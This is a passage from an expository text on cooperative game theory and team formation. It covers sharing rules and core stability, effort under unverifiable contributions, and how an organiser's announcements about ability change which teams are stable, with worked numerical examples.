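But a ranks D above X, which is a contradiction. Pycia then extends the argument to longer cycles. Without cycles, a core partition exists.

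The argument requires a coalition that includes a, b and c, so it doesn't apply when only pairs can form. Two roommates are together in only one possible pair, so they can't disagree about how to rank the coalitions they share. Roommates' preferences are therefore always pairwise aligned, but a stable pairing may not exist.

The theorem is about a sharing rule across all possible outputs, so the link between aligned preferences and stability can fail in a single game. Pycia shows this with two firms, f and g, and two workers who use the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which divides output in proportion to the utility each member would get from having all of it. With one set of outputs, firm f and worker 1 disagree about hiring worker 2 as well, but a stable partition exists. With another set, preferences are aligned but no stable partition exists. Firm f prefers worker 2 to worker 1 (13.9 against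 13.1), worker 2 prefers to be with worker 1 at firm g (11.4 against 11.1), and worker 1 prefers to be alone with firm f (13.9 against 13.0).

Equal sharing passes Pycia's test, and so does Nash bargaining, in which members choose the shares that maximise the product of their utilities. At that maximum, the ratio of utility to marginal utility is the same for every member of the coalition. The higher this ratio, the more each member gets, so everyone ranks coalitions by it, even though members get different amounts. Conversely, Pycia proves that under the same assumptions, any aligned rule that shares out all the output works like Nash bargaining, with each person's utility replaced by some fixed "bargaining function". If coalitions divide output by fixed percentages, the rule passes the test only if the ratio between any two people's shares is the same in every coalition they could both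 be in, except the one containing everybody. The 5:3:1 weights meet this condition, but the seniority rule does not, because A and C get equal shares as a pair, while A gets twice as much as C in a trio with D.

Pycia links alignment to an older idea called consistency. A rule is consistent if, when some members leave with their shares, applying it again to what remains gives the others the same shares as before. The seniority rule is not consistent, because if D takes 3 and leaves {A,C,D}, it would divide the remaining 9 equally between A and C, who previously had 6 and 3. *Rationing rules and stable coalition structures* (Gallo and Inarra, 2018) also uses consistency to describe which rules lead to core partitions when members' claims add up to more than the output. It combines consistency with the condition that nobody's share falls when output rises, though Gallo and Inarra corrected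 the exact statement of their theorem in 2024. *Solidarity to achieve stability*, by Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and colleagues, starts from fairness instead and shows that sharing rules with a property called solidarity lead to stable partitions.

Stable rules can still produce different firms. In the lawyers' example, equal sharing prevented the largest firm from forming, whereas Pycia finds that, among stable rules, equal sharing gives the firm that includes everybody the best chance of being stable. The two results rest on different assumptions about output. Pycia draws each coalition's output at random from a distribution that depends only on the coalition's size. Nobody contributes more than anyone else on average, so a larger share for one person only gives the others a reason to leave. The lawyers differ in ability, so an equal split gives the two best earners a reason to leave the third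 out.

### When nobody can check how hard teammates work

In the games so far, a team's output depends only on who is on it. Tumennasan (2011), in *Do Contracts Help?*, lets it depend on effort as well. Player i has a productivity λᵢ and chooses an effort eᵢ after joining a team S, and the player's payoff is

Uᵢ(S) = ρ(|S|) × f(the sum of λⱼeⱼ over all j in S) − c(eᵢ).

Here f turns the team's combined effort into output, c is the cost of effort, and ρ is the fraction of the output that each member gets, which can depend on the team's size. If the output is a public good within the team, such as a shared software tool, everyone gets all of it and ρ = 1. If members split the output equally, ρ is 1 divided by the team's size. Teams may also have a maximum size.

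If nobody can verify effort and members can't pay each other, each person chooses the effort that is best for them given what the others do. Tumennasan proves that every team then has exactly one set of efforts that its members would stick to. People can therefore work out in advance what each team would be worth to them, which makes team formation a hedonic game.

Suppose three players have productivities of 3, 2 and 1, output equals combined effort, and an effort of e costs e²/2. If the output is a public good, each player's best effort equals their productivity.

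| Team | Payoffs if output is a public good | Payoffs if members split it equally |
|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 4.5, 2 and 0.5 | 4.5, 2 and 0.5 |
| {1,2} | 8.5 and 11 | 2.13 and 2.75 |
| {1,3} | 5.5 and 9.5 | 1.38 and 2.38 |
| {2,3} | 3 and 4.5 | 0.75 and 1.13 |
| {1,2,3} | 9.5, 12 and 13.5 | 1.06, 1.33 and 1.5 |

Player 2 gets more than player 1 from their pair because both enjoy the same output and player 2 spends less effort on it, but they still rank teams the same way. With a public good, every extra member helps, and everyone prefers more productive teammates. The most productive players therefore fill the first team, the next most productive fill the second, and so on, which gives a top coalition at each step.

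If members split the output equally, player 1 gets less than half as much from any team as from working alone, because people work less when others share the benefit. Player 2 would like to work with player 1, who would refuse. Tumennasan proves that everyone works alone in this case. The lawyers avoid this outcome because working together makes them more productive, whereas in Tumennasan's model one person's effort substitutes for another's.

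Between these two extremes, players can disagree about team size. For example, if each member gets 90% of the output in a pair and 80% in a trio, and the productivities are 3, 2 and 1.6, player 1 prefers the trio to a pair with player 2 (about 7.1 against 6.9), while player 2 prefers the pair (about 8.9 against 8.7). The trio is still stable, because player 2 could only leave alone or with player 3, and would be much worse off either way. Tumennasan proves that a stable partition exists if teams have at most two members, or at most four when the cost of effort is quadratic, as it is here.

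With larger teams, this kind of disagreement can prevent stability. Tumennasan's example has 500 players, the first slightly more productive than the rest, and no limit on team size. Player 1 leaves the team {1,2,3} to join players 4 to 500. Player 4 then leaves that team to join players 2 and 3, who then leave player 4 to rejoin player 1. The example shows that a general guarantee of stability is impossible, but player 1's payoffs from the teams in this cycle differ by only a few billionths, so it doesn't suggest that such cycles are common.

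Verifiable effort can make teams less stable. Suppose three players all have a productivity of 1, only pairs can form, and output is a public good. If a contract can enforce effort, players 1 and 2 might agree on an effort of 2 each, which gives both a payoff of 2. Player 3, left alone with 0.5, can offer player 1 an effort of 2.1. Player 1 would then get 2.1 and player 3 about 1.9, so the pair breaks up, and the player left behind can make a similar offer. If nobody can verify effort, player 1 has no reason to believe this offer, because player 3 would choose an effort of 1 once on the team. Any pair then gives its members 1.5 each, a quarter less than under the contract, but the partition is stable because nobody gains by changing partners.

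This depends on team members being unable to pay each other. Tumennasan shows that no team of two or more is stable if effort is unverifiable and members can make payments that depend on the team's output and add up to zero. Bengt Hölmström had shown that such payments can't make a team fully efficient, and Patrick Legros and Steven Matthews showed that they can bring it as close to efficiency as the members like. Members can therefore always find another contract that makes them all better off, so they never settle on one. If output is a public good, working alone isn't stable either, so no stable partition exists.

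## Teams formed on estimates of ability

Tumennasan's players know how productive everyone is but can't check how hard their teammates work. Often people also don't know how good their possible teammates are. A student choosing partners in the first week of a course may know only classmates' earlier grades, which give a rough idea of how likely they are to do well. Hssaine and Banerjee model teams that form on such estimates. In their model, a partition is group stable only if it puts the strongest people together, the next strongest together, and so on. This partition can have the highest total payoff or the lowest, depending on how much an extra able member adds to a team.

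### Ability as a probability

Person i is able to do the task with probability pᵢ, and everyone knows everyone's probability. Abilities are independent, so learning that one person is able wouldn't change anyone's estimate of another person's ability. Hssaine and Banerjee group people with the same probability into clusters, such as students with the same grades. All teams have the same size a, and every cluster has enough people to fill a whole number of teams.

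Suppose people don't know their own ability for certain. Hssaine and Banerjee call such people self-agnostic, and give the example of a student with no experience in the subject. A self-aware person knows their own ability. Suppose also, for now, that no organiser announces anything that would change the estimates.

Every member of a team gets the same payoff u(j), which rises with the number j of able members. The payoff could be a shared mark or the team's chance of completing its task. One of Hssaine and Banerjee's motivating cases is the DREAM Challenges, online competitions in biology and medicine where competitors work alone in the first round and then have to pair up with partners they choose.

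### What a team expects to get

Let P(j) be the probability that exactly j members of team t are able. The expected payoff is

Uᵢ(t) = P(0)u(0) + P(1)u(1) + … + P(a)u(a).

Members have the same information and get the same payoff, so this number is the same for all of them, and we can write it as U(t).

We can find the probabilities by adding one person at a time. Someone with probability p leaves the number of able members at j with probability 1 − p and raises it to j + 1 with probability p. For a team with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the steps are:

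| Members so far | None able | One able | Two able | Three able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | | |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.72 | |
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.006 | 0.092 | 0.398 | 0.504 |

If the payoffs for zero to three able members are 0, 1, 4 and 9, this team's expected payoff is 0.092 × 1 + 0.398 × 4 + 0.504 × 9 = 6.22 per member.

To see how one member affects the team, let r be the other a − 1 members, and let P(j) now be the probability that exactly j of them are able. If the remaining member has probability p, the team expects

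U = [the sum of P(j)u(j)] + p × G(r), where G(r) = the sum of P(j)[u(j + 1) − u(j)].

G(r) is how much more an able person would add to the group r than an unable one. It is positive because u rises with every able member. Replacing someone whose probability of being able is p with someone whose probability is q therefore changes each member's expected payoff by (q − p)G(r), a gain whenever q > p. Hssaine and Banerjee prove the version for pairs, in which people rank possible partners by their probability of being able.

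### Why only the sorted partition is group stable

Suppose that no two people have the same probability, and take any group stable partition. Let t be the team with the highest expected payoff, U(t). If t doesn't consist of the a strongest people, it has a member i who is weaker than some outsider j. If j replaces i, the team's expected payoff rises above U(t), so the remaining members of t gain. So does j, whose old team had an expected payoff of at most U(t). This contradicts group stability, so t must consist of the a strongest people.

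For the same reason, the best of the remaining teams must consist of the *a* strongest remaining people, and so on down to the last team. So only the sorted partition can be group stable.

Forming the best team of size a, then repeating this with the people who remain, gives a partition in the core. Smaller teams can't block it because an extra member never lowers the expected payoff. Larger teams could, since everyone would like more teammates, so the rules have to limit team size to a.

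Every core partition into teams of size a is group stable, so the sorted partition is also the only one in the core. In the nine-player game, a partition could be group stable without being in the core because replacing one member at a time would first have led players 1, 4 and 7 to a worthless team. Here, replacing a member with a stronger player improves a team whoever else is on it, so any team that isn't the best possible can gain by replacing one member.

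If some students have the same probability, the proof shows only that the teams are sorted by probability. Students in the same cluster can swap places without changing anyone's expected payoff.

### Six people in two teams

Suppose six people have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and must form two teams of three. A mixed division puts the 0.9 person with the 0.4 and 0.3 people, and the 0.8 and 0.7 people with the 0.2 person. The teams' probabilities then sum to 1.6 and 1.7, which is as close to equal as possible. The table compares the two divisions under two payoff functions.

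| Division | Payoff per member if u = 0, 1, 4, 9 | Total for all six | Payoff per member if u = 0, 3, 5, 6 | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted: {0.9, 0.8, 0.7}, {0.4, 0.3, 0.2} | 6.22 and 1.42 | 22.92 | 5.29 and 2.44 | 23.19 |
| Mixed: {0.9, 0.4, 0.3}, {0.8, 0.7, 0.2} | 3.10 and 3.42 | 19.56 | 4.05 and 4.24 | 24.87 |

The mixed division isn't group stable under either payoff function, because the 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 people would all gain if the 0.9 person replaced the 0.2 person. With u = 0, 1, 4, 9, the 0.9 person's expected payoff would rise from 3.10 to 6.22, and that of the 0.8 and 0.7 people from 3.42 to 6.22. With u = 0, 3, 5, 6, the gains would be smaller, from 4.05 to 5.29 for the 0.9 person and from 4.24 to 5.29 for the other two.

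The other three people end up together and lose in both cases. With u = 0, 1, 4, 9, they lose less than the others gain, so the total rises by 3.36. With u = 0, 3, 5, 6, the 0.4 and 0.3 people lose 1.61 each and the 0.2 person loses 1.80, or 5.02 together. The three who change teams gain 3.34, so the total falls by 1.68, or about 7%.

### Convex and concave payoffs

Hssaine and Banerjee call u convex if each extra able member adds at least as much as the one before, and strictly concave if each adds less. For example, the payoffs 0, 1, 4, 9 are convex because they rise by 1, 3 and 5, while 0, 3, 5, 6 are strictly concave because they rise by 3, 2 and 1. Hssaine and Banerjee associate convex payoffs with tasks so hard that a team benefits greatly from more skilled people, and concave payoffs with tasks that one skilled person can mostly do alone.

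For pairs whose abilities are known, the link to total welfare takes one line. If h people are able, l people are not, and m pairs have one of each, the total payoff is

h × u(2) + l × u(0) + m × [2u(1) − u(2) − u(0)].

If u is convex, the bracket is negative or zero, so mixed pairs never raise the total. If u is strictly concave, the bracket is positive, so mixed pairs always raise it.

G is also useful for larger teams with uncertain abilities. When the 0.9 person in the example trades places with the 0.2 person, the 0.9 person joins the 0.8 and 0.7 people, and the 0.2 person joins the 0.4 and 0.3 people. With concave payoffs, G is 1.5 for the strong pair and 2.3 for the weak pair, so an able third member adds more to the weak pair. The swap moves 0.7 of probability from the weak pair to the strong one, which changes the total by 3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 2.3) = −1.68. With convex payoffs, G is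 4.0 for the strong pair and 2.4 for the weak one, so the same swap raises the total by 3.36.

In fact, the sorted partition has the highest total of all partitions into teams of size a if u is strictly convex, and the lowest if it is strictly concave. To see this, take any other partition. It must include two teams that overlap, meaning that the strongest member of each is stronger than the weakest member of the other. The strongest member of either team could swap places with the weakest member of the other, so there are two possible swaps. For each swap, divide the change in the total by the difference between the two people's probabilities. Adding up the results, apart from the factor a, gives

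[G(first team without its weakest member) − G(first team without its strongest member)] + [the same difference for the second team].

With strictly convex payoffs, stronger teammates make G larger, so both brackets are positive and at least one swap raises the total. Only the sorted partition can therefore have the highest total. With strictly concave payoffs, both brackets are negative and at least one swap lowers the total, so only the sorted partition can have the lowest total.

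There are ten ways to divide the six people into two trios. With concave payoffs, the only group stable division has the lowest total of the ten, and the mixed division in the table has the highest.

The loss can be large. Suppose two people are certainly able and two are certainly not, and each member of a pair gets 0, 10 or 11 if the pair has zero, one or two able members. Two mixed pairs would give everyone 10, a total of 40. But the able people would each gain 1 by pairing up, which would leave the others with nothing and lower the total to 22.

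Payoffs like these are common in problem-solving. In *Sorting with Teams* (2021), a team succeeds if any member knows how to solve the problem. Output is then highest when workers who always know the solution are teamed with workers who never do, and these teams get the most valuable projects.

Pooling information also has diminishing returns. In *Matching information*, Chade and Eeckhout (2018) find that when experts differ in the precision of their information, it is generally best to diversify teams, which in teams of two means pairing the best expert with the worst. For example, suppose pairs of experts estimate a quantity whose variance is 1, their errors are independent, and their precisions (1 divided by the variance of their errors) are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The variance remaining after a pair's estimate is 1/(1 + the pair's total precision). Pairing 4 with 2 and 1 with 0.5 leaves variances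 of 0.14 and 0.40, averaging 0.27. Pairing 4 with 0.5 and 2 with 1 leaves 0.18 and 0.25, averaging 0.22. But if partners share the credit for accuracy equally, the two best experts would rather work together.

### What payments between teammates would change

With concave payoffs, the people who lose from sorting lose more than the others gain, so they would be willing to pay to prevent it. Marks aren't transferable, but prize money is. Suppose the payoffs 0, 3, 5 and 6 are amounts of money, and members of the mixed teams agree on these payments:

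| Probability of being able | Equal share in the mixed team | Payment received or made | Payoff after payment | Payoff in the sorted team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.05 | +2.17 | 6.22 | 5.29 |
| 0.4 | 4.05 | −0.83 | 3.22 | 2.44 |
| 0.3 | 4.05 | −1.34 | 2.71 | 2.44 |
| 0.8 | 4.24 | +1.32 | 5.56 | 5.29 |
| 0.7 | 4.24 | +0.69 | 4.93 | 5.29 |
| 0.2 | 4.24 | −2.01 | 2.23 | 2.44 |

No trio can now do better by leaving, even if its members can divide their money as they like. If a trio's probabilities add up to s, the payoffs in the table give its members 1.5(s − 1.6)(s − 1.7) more in total than they could earn together. This is negative only when s is between 1.6 and 1.7, which can't happen because s is always a multiple of 0.1. For example, the three strongest people receive 16.71 in total and would earn 15.87 as a team. The person with probability 0.7 would prefer the sorted team with equal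 shares, but can't offer the other two enough to make them leave.

*Gender Norms in a Simple Model of Matching with Imperfectly Transferable Utility* (Clark, 2025) makes the same contrast for marriage. If partners can't transfer any utility and everyone prefers a more educated partner, the most educated man and woman marry each other, whether or not this maximises total output. If partners can transfer utility freely, the equilibrium maximises total output, so the most educated may marry the least educated.

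Some cases fall in between. In one of Clark's examples, a couple's income is (x + y)ʳ, where x and y are the partners' types, and they spend a fraction α of it on private goods and the rest on goods they share. One partner can compensate the other only out of private spending. High types marry low types if α is above r and each other if α is below r. With r = 0.5, which gives diminishing returns, high types marry low types if couples spend 80% of their income privately, and each other if couples spend 40% privately.

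Prices can replace these payments in large markets. Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2026), in *Competitive Many-to-One Matching*, study firms that hire whole workforces and schools that admit whole classes. When wages or tuition fees can differ between people, the equilibrium maximises total value, and diminishing returns to skill favour mixed groups. But if everybody at a school pays the same fee, the school can't reward able students for the benefit they bring to their classmates. The equilibrium can then separate students by ability even though mixing them would create more value. Kolotilin and Wolitzky suggest that regulators may want to look at agreements among colleges not to offer merit scholarships. Hssaine and Banerjee's model has no individual prices, so people can get better teammates only by being better teammates themselves.

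### What the result depends on

The sorted partition depends on the payoff rising with the number of able members, regardless of which members they are. Suppose a project needs a programmer and a writer, and a pair gets 10 if it has one of each and both are able. Ana and Ben are programmers whose probabilities of being able are 0.9 and 0.8, and Chloe and Dev are writers whose probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

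| Pair | Expected payoff per member |
|---|---|
| Ana and Chloe | 6.3 |
| Ben and Chloe | 5.6 |
| Ana and Dev | 3.6 |
| Ben and Dev | 3.2 |
| Ana and Ben | 0 |
| Chloe and Dev | 0 |

Ana and Ben are the two most reliable people but are worth nothing as a pair. The only group stable partition is {Ana, Chloe}, {Ben, Dev}, which sorts people within each role. Letting people choose their own teams may be especially useful for work like this. *Team formation with complementary skills* (Buyukboyaci and Robbett, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment with real tasks that found a strong positive interaction between letting people form their own teams and letting members specialise.

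Location can matter as much as roles. *Structural Stability of a Family of Group Formation Games* (Wang, Moharrami and colleagues, 2021) models groups whose members all get the same payoff, which rises with their combined resources and falls as they become more spread out. The paper proves that there is always a partition in which no part of a group would gain by moving to another group that would accept it. In such a partition, the people with the most resources may not be grouped together. For example, if only pairs can form and each member's payoff is the pair's total resources minus the distance between them, two people with resources of 5 who live 8 apart would get 2 each as a pair. If each has a neighbour at distance 1 with resources of 3, they would each get 7 by pairing with that neighbour instead.

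Which teams are stable also depends on whether members' abilities are independent. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev now have probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 of being able and do the same kind of work. Each member of a pair gets 0, 10 or 11 when neither, one or both are able. Ben learned everything he knows from Ana, so he is able only if she is. Ana and Ben would then expect 0.6 × 11 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.6 each, because Ben helps only when Ana could have done the task without him. If their abilities were independent, they would expect 9.22 each and would be the best pair. With Ben's ability dependent on hers, Ana pairs with Chloe, for 8.85 each, which leaves Ben and Dev with 7.84 each. Everyone is better off than in the sorted partition, where Ana and Ben would get 7.6 each and Chloe and Dev 7.2 each.

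*Why Informationally Diverse Teams Need Not Form, Even When Efficient* (Kambhampati, Segura-Rodriguez and Shao, 2022) studies four equally skilled workers who form pairs to estimate an unknown quantity and split the profit equally. In a diverse pair, the members' errors tend to cancel out, while in a homogeneous pair, the members tend to make the same mistakes. Total profit is highest with as many diverse pairs as possible, but the core may include partitions with fewer. Suppose workers 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4 would be diverse pairs, and all others would be homogeneous. The partition {1,2}, {3,4} has two diverse pairs. But if 2 and 3 pair up first, neither has a reason to leave, and 1 and 4 are left to form a homogeneous pair. This can't happen if 1 and 4 would also be a diverse pair, because then the workers left over from any diverse pair are a diverse pair too.

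Kambhampati and colleagues also let workers choose how much information to gather. In a homogeneous pair, one worker gathers all of it and the other none. A worker may therefore leave a productive, diverse pair for a homogeneous one in which someone else gathers the information.

Kambhampati and colleagues compare their results with the experience of Oticon, a Danish hearing-aid manufacturer that lost almost half its equity in 1987 and then let employees choose their own projects. The change was profitable at first, but some teams became far better than others, and people could leave a project whenever they saw a better one. Oticon later appointed project managers and gave employees stock options. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the options may have made employees care about how their choices affected other teams. Oticon's experience is consistent with their results, but one company's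 history isn't enough to establish that its problems were caused by employees sorting themselves into teams.

If people disagree about each other's abilities, there may be no stable partition. Suppose four people have to form pairs, and each judges the others from their own past experience. Person 1 thinks person 2 is able with probability 0.9 and person 3 with probability 0.6. Person 2 gives 0.9 to person 3 and 0.6 to person 1, and person 3 gives 0.9 to person 1 and 0.6 to person 2. All three give person 4 a probability of 0.2. These estimates produce the cycle from Gale and Shapley's roommate example.

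Knowing one's own ability is less disruptive if people still agree about everyone else's. An able person and an unable one expect different payoffs from the same team, but both expect more when a teammate's probability is higher. So the *a* strongest people would still all choose each other, and the sorted partition is still the only one in the core.

The result also depends on how teammates share the payoff. Suppose four people have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, a pair's output is the sum of its members' probabilities, and the stronger member leads the pair and takes 75% of the output. The sorted partition, which pairs 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.4 with 0.3, is unstable because the 0.8 and 0.3 people would both gain by pairing up. The 0.8 person's payoff would rise from 0.43 to 0.83, and the 0.3 person's from 0.18 to 0.28. The only group stable pairing is 0.9 with 0.4 and 0.8 with 0.3.

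People can still sort when shares are unequal, though they may sort by something other than ability. Pycia finds that when a sharing rule leads to a core partition whatever the coalitions' outputs, people with similar bargaining functions tend to end up in the same coalitions. Under Nash bargaining, for example, these functions are people's utilities, so attitudes to risk can determine who works with whom.

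## How an organiser's information changes which teams are stable

If each extra able member adds less than the one before, the teams people form for themselves have the lowest total payoff of any division. An organiser may want to prevent this but be unable to assign people to teams or pay them to mix. However, the organiser often has better information, such as test results that only a course instructor has seen.

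Hssaine and Banerjee ask what such an organiser should announce. They find that a well-chosen announcement can lead people to form better teams, but only if they don't know their own ability. Some of their results need changes, though, because an announcement can make one person's ability depend on another's.

Some organisers already release information like this. NovoEd, a platform for online courses, had students privately rate their groupmates, turned the ratings into a ranking, and let students use it to choose groups for later courses. Hssaine and Banerjee cite retention of 50–70% among NovoEd students who completed the first assignment, compared with 10% in the average large online course. This gap is weak evidence that the ranking improved retention, because students who finish a first assignment are more likely to stay anyway.

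### The announcement rule and its two constraints

People again belong to clusters according to their known probability of being able. Let θᵢ be 1 if person i is able and 0 if not. An ability profile lists everyone's θ. For teams of two, events happen in this order:

1. The organiser publishes a rule that gives, for every possible ability profile, the ranking of people to announce. The rule may involve chance.
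2. The organiser learns the actual profile and announces a ranking to everybody.
3. People work out how likely each profile is, given the ranking and the rule.
4. They form stable pairs on the basis of these new estimates.

Economists call this Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The organiser can choose how much to reveal but has to follow the published rule. Hssaine and Banerjee suggest publishing the rule as an open-source script so that people can check it.

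The rule must meet two constraints. The first is that people must be able to believe the ranking. If they don't know their own ability, this means that anyone in the ranking has an expected ability at least as high as the next person's:

E[θ of the person in place k | ranking] ≥ E[θ of the person in place k + 1 | ranking].

The top two people then pair up, followed by the next two, and so on. The second constraint, participation, requires that nobody be worse off than if the organiser had said nothing, in which case people would pair up within their own clusters.

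Finding the best rule is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with one variable for each combination of a profile and a ranking. The programme has 46,080 variables for six people and 3.7 billion for ten, so Hssaine and Banerjee look for good rules by reasoning about them directly.

### Six people and a ranking they can believe

Suppose six people, A to F, are each able with probability 2/3. Each member of a pair gets 0, 2 or 3 if the pair has zero, one or two able members, so the payoffs are strictly concave. A, B, C and D turn out to be able, and E and F don't.

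If the organiser announces the truth, the four able people pair up with each other, and E and F are left together. The total payoff is 4 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 12. With one able pair and two mixed pairs, the total would be 2 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 14. But C and D would never accept unable partners if they knew that both C and D were able.

The organiser can avoid this by announcing the ranking A, B, C, E, D, F for both the actual profile and one in which C, D, E and F all have the opposite ability. Each profile has four able people, so the two were equally likely beforehand, and people who hear the ranking give each a probability of one half.

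| Person | Able in the actual profile | Able in the other profile | Expected ability after the ranking | Partner | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 1 | B | 3 |
| B | yes | yes | 1 | A | 3 |
| C | yes | no | 0.5 | E | 2 |
| E | no | yes | 0.5 | C | 2 |
| D | yes | no | 0.5 | F | 2 |
| F | no | yes | 0.5 | D | 2 |

C knows that exactly one of C and E is able, but not which. C therefore accepts an unable partner if C is able, because this guarantees an able partner if C is not. C would rather pair with A, for an expected payoff of 2.5, but A already gets 3 with B. No two people would both gain by pairing up, so the pairs are stable.

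### The best announcement when people don't know their own ability

With convex payoffs, the best rule is to announce the true order. Able people then pair up, which is what they want and also gives the highest total payoff. The participation constraint could fail because unable people end up together. Suppose each member of a pair gets 0, 1 or 3 when the pair has no, one or two able members. Someone who would otherwise have been in a mixed pair is equally likely to be its able member, who gains 2 from the announcement, or its unable member, who loses 1. People who don't know which they are therefore gain on average.

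With strictly concave payoffs, the organiser wants as many mixed pairs as possible. In a single cluster, the method from the six-person example achieves this for every profile. Hssaine and Banerjee call the resulting division "First Best", because even assigning people to pairs directly could not improve on it.

This is not always possible with several clusters. If everyone in one cluster is certainly able and everyone in another certainly isn't, the organiser has no information that people lack, and the able people will pair up whatever the organiser announces. Hssaine and Banerjee instead propose mixing as much as possible within each cluster. They prove that, as the clusters grow, the expected number of pairs without an able member approaches the lowest number any rule in their programme can achieve.

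The theorem requires each cluster's probability of a member being able to be far enough from one half that the cluster almost certainly has a majority of able or of unable people. The required distance is √(ln n / n) for a cluster of n people, or about 0.21 for 100 people and 0.03 for 10,000. If both clusters have an able majority, pairing able with unable people inside each cluster gives every unable person an able partner. The difficult case is when a strong cluster has able people left over and a weak one has unable people left over. Hssaine and Banerjee argue that the organiser then has almost no leverage, because people in the strong cluster can be confident that most of the others in it are able.

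### Why expected ability is not enough

That argument assumes that people always prefer partners with higher expected ability. With independent abilities, they do. But C and D were independent before the announcement, and afterwards they are either both able or both unable. For payoffs 0, 2 and 3, the expected payoff of a pair is

E[u] = 2(E[θᵢ] + E[θⱼ]) − E[θᵢθⱼ],

where E[θᵢθⱼ] is the probability that both are able. For general payoffs, the last term has the coefficient u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0), which is negative if payoffs are strictly concave. So although D and E both have an expected ability of 0.5, C expects 2 with E, who is able exactly when C isn't, and only 1.5 with D.

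Hssaine and Banerjee's first proposition is that person i's expected payoff never falls as partner j's expected ability rises, including after an announcement. Their proof writes the payoff in terms of q, the probability that j is able, and p₁ and p₀, the probabilities that i is able when j is and when j isn't. It then raises q while holding p₁ and p₀ fixed. But the probability that i is able is qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀, so raising q also changes that probability unless p₁ = p₀. For example, if exactly one of the two is able, then p₁ = 0 and p₀ = 1, and raising q from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers i's probability from 0.55 to 0.45. So the proof compares two different people with different partners, when it should compare one person's options.

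A counterexample shows that the mistake matters for the theorem about several clusters. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 0.55 probability of being able, another 10,000 each have a 0.45 probability, and pairs with no, one and two able people have payoffs of 0, 2 and 3. Mixing within clusters leaves about 10% of the strong cluster in pairs of two able people, and about 10% of the weak cluster in pairs with none. The average payoffs are 2.1 in the strong cluster and 1.8 in the weak one, or 1.95 overall.

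The organiser could instead pair each person in the strong cluster with someone in the weak one. About 55% of the strong cluster are able and about 55% of the weak cluster aren't, so nearly all the pairs can be mixed, with one able person and one who isn't. Suppose the organiser picks at random among the pairings with the most mixed pairs and announces only who should work with whom. Everybody then expects almost 2. Two people from the strong cluster would still each be able with probability 0.55, independently, and would expect 4 × 0.55 − 0.55² = 1.90 as a pair, so they would rather keep their partners from the weak cluster.

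Everyone also does better than with no announcement, which would give the two clusters expected payoffs of 1.90 and 1.60. The expected number of pairs without an able member is about 28, compared with about 500 if people mix only within clusters, and the difference grows in proportion to the number of people. The programme excludes this rule because the rule pairs people with expected abilities of 0.55 and 0.45 while others with 0.55 are available. Hssaine and Banerjee's own definition of a stable matching, which concerns expected payoffs, allows the rule.

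So the organiser has more influence than the theorem suggests, but that influence is limited. With these payoffs, this rule works only if the probability in the strong cluster is below about 0.586. If the clusters had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two people from the strong cluster would expect 2.79 from teaming up and would not accept 2.

The results for convex payoffs and for a single cluster still hold when abilities are correlated. Once the organiser has announced the truth, nobody's ability is uncertain, so no correlation remains. In a single cluster with concave payoffs, the correlation makes the recommended pairs more attractive, as it does for C and E.

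### Nobody worse off: after each announcement or on average?

Hssaine and Banerjee's optimisation problem requires that, after every possible announcement, each person expects at least as much as they would with no announcement. For people who don't know their own ability, their proofs show only the weaker result that nobody loses on average over all possible announcements.

The six-person example meets the weaker requirement because the rule gives each person 2.29 on average over all profiles, more than the 4 × 2/3 − (2/3)² = 2.22 they would expect with no announcement. It fails the stronger requirement because four of the six expect only 2 after the ranking A, B, C, E, D, F. With convex payoffs, announcing the true order also fails the stronger requirement, since people who learn that they and their partner are both unable get the lowest possible payoff.

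If people have to sign up before the announcement, the average is the right test. For example, an instructor might ask students at the start of term to agree to use the ranking. If people can ignore a ranking they don't like, the stricter test is more appropriate.

For a single cluster, the organiser can pass both tests by revealing less. Suppose the organiser picks at random among the pairings with as many mixed pairs as possible and announces only the pairs, or equivalently a ranking that lists the pairs in random order. Nobody can tell a good place from a bad one, so everyone expects the average of 2.29 after every announcement. The pairs are also stable, because a person expects 2.29 from their partner and only 2.20 from anyone else. The probability that both people are able is 0.37 for partners and 0.46 for two people from different pairs.

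This works for any cluster size and any strictly concave payoffs. Partners are both able less often than two people picked at random, so two people from different pairs are both able more often. This makes them worse partners for each other when payoffs are concave. With convex payoffs, the organiser can instead announce a pairing with as many pairs of two able people as possible, without saying which pairs those are.

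### When people know their own ability

An able person who knows it has no use for assurance against being unable. With a concave payoff, such a person gets

u(1) + [u(2) − u(1)] × (the probability that the partner is able).

An announcement leaves an able person no worse off only if it gives them at least the same chance of an able partner as they would have without it. If this holds for every able person, there must be at least as many pairs of two able people as there would be without the announcement. But the total payoff rises only if there are fewer such pairs. Therefore no announcement rule can raise the total payoff without making some able people worse off.

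With convex payoffs, the total payoff rises only if more unable people work with each other. They prevent this because each of them would lose from it.

In the six-person example, announcing only the pairs lowers an able person's chance of an able partner from 67% to 56%, so their payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.56. An unable person's payoff rises from 1.33 to 1.76. People who don't know whether they are able gain from the rule on average, because unable people gain more than able people lose.

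Neither of the problems above affects this theorem. Hssaine and Banerjee's proof doesn't use stability, so it doesn't matter how people rank partners. It also requires only that people don't lose on average, given their own ability, so no improvement is possible under the stricter test either.

Most people know something about their own ability but not everything. Hssaine and Banerjee suggest studying people who know which cluster they belong to when the others don't. They expect that an organiser could then do far better than by mixing within clusters if payoffs are concave, but they leave this for future work.

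### Larger teams

Hssaine and Banerjee show that the results for people who don't know their own ability extend to teams of any fixed size, where stability means group stability. Announcing the true order is still best for convex payoffs. The participation constraint follows because a rule that treats everyone in a cluster alike gives them all the same expected payoff, so nobody loses on average unless the cluster's total falls.

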